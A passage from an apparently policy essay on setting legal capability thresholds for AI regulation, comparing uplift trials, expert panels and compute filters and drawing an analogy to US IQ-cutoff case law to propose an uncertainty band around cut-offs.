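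| Minimum elicitation | Fair: depends on participants' skill with AI | Fair: can ask for more effort, but has no fixed minimum | Fair: the law can prescribe one for the second stage |
| Harm-based cut-off | Good: can state how much help is too much | Fair: can reason from harm, but may not agree | Fair: possible at the second stage |
| Predictability | Poor: results arrive late | Poor: depends on who sits on the panel | Fair: developers know whether they must test, but not the result |
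| Resistance to gaming | Fair: unskilled participants can lower the result | Fair: can spot odd results, but companies can lobby it | Fair: the filter is hard to fake, the tests less so |
| Continuity | Poor: participants and free tools change | Fair: can explain changes, but members also change | Fair: both stages need updating |
| Cost | Poor: slow and labour-intensive | Fair: needs scarce experts | Good: spares most small developers |
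| Right to contest | Poor: a repeat may take months | Poor: hard to prove a judgement wrong | Fair: easy at the first stage, harder at the second |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because low cost can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. Compute does well on the criteria that matter most for a first filter, and an uplift trial does well on the two that matter most for deciding what safeguards a model needs. The combined design has no poor marks, but its quality is limited by the tests in its second stage.

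### Whether an imperfect measure is good enough

A sceptic could argue that no measure will meet all nine criteria, because some of the criteria conflict and better tests won't change that. Realistic tests take longer, so testers can run fewer of them and the results are noisier. Logic problems give stable scores but reveal little about a model's hacking ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, finds that the evidence does not identify a universal threshold. It recommends supplementing capability thresholds with other evidence about safety and governance.

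The sceptic is probably right about the conflicts, but they don't rule out a useful law. American courts have long had to use IQ scores, which are also imperfect, to decide whether a state may execute someone, because the Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability. Florida once treated any score above 70 as proof that a prisoner had no such disability, but the Supreme Court struck that rule down in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). When a score is near the cutoff, courts must allow for measurement error and consider how well the person copes with everyday life, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court to Review How IQ Scores May Redefine Intellectual Disability*.

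A later US Supreme Court case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), involved an Alabama prisoner with five IQ scores from 72 to 78. All were above the state's cutoff of 70, but the margin of error for the lowest extended down to 69. The trial judge called it a "close case", also considered school records and testimony, and found that the prisoner had an intellectual disability. Alabama suggested several ways to combine the scores, including the average, the median and the highest score. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in May 2026 without choosing one. Justice Sotomayor wrote that all the parties agreed the Constitution does not prescribe a single formula.

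The comparison has limits. IQ tests come with published error ranges, whereas only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Alabama's case also spent about two decades in the federal courts, but an AI model can be obsolete within a year. A law on AI would need the extra evidence within weeks, so it would have to specify in advance which further tests to run.

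One way to do this is to replace the single cut-off with a band. Models below the band would have no extra duties, those above it would have all of them, and those inside it would take a fuller set of tests. In the earlier example, the cut-off for general ability was 1.95 and the margin of error was 0.17, which gives a band from 1.78 to 2.12. Model A, at 2.00, and Model B, at 1.93, would both be inside it. If Company B had trained Model B to be especially good at hacking, the fuller tests could reveal that ability even though the general score did not reflect it.
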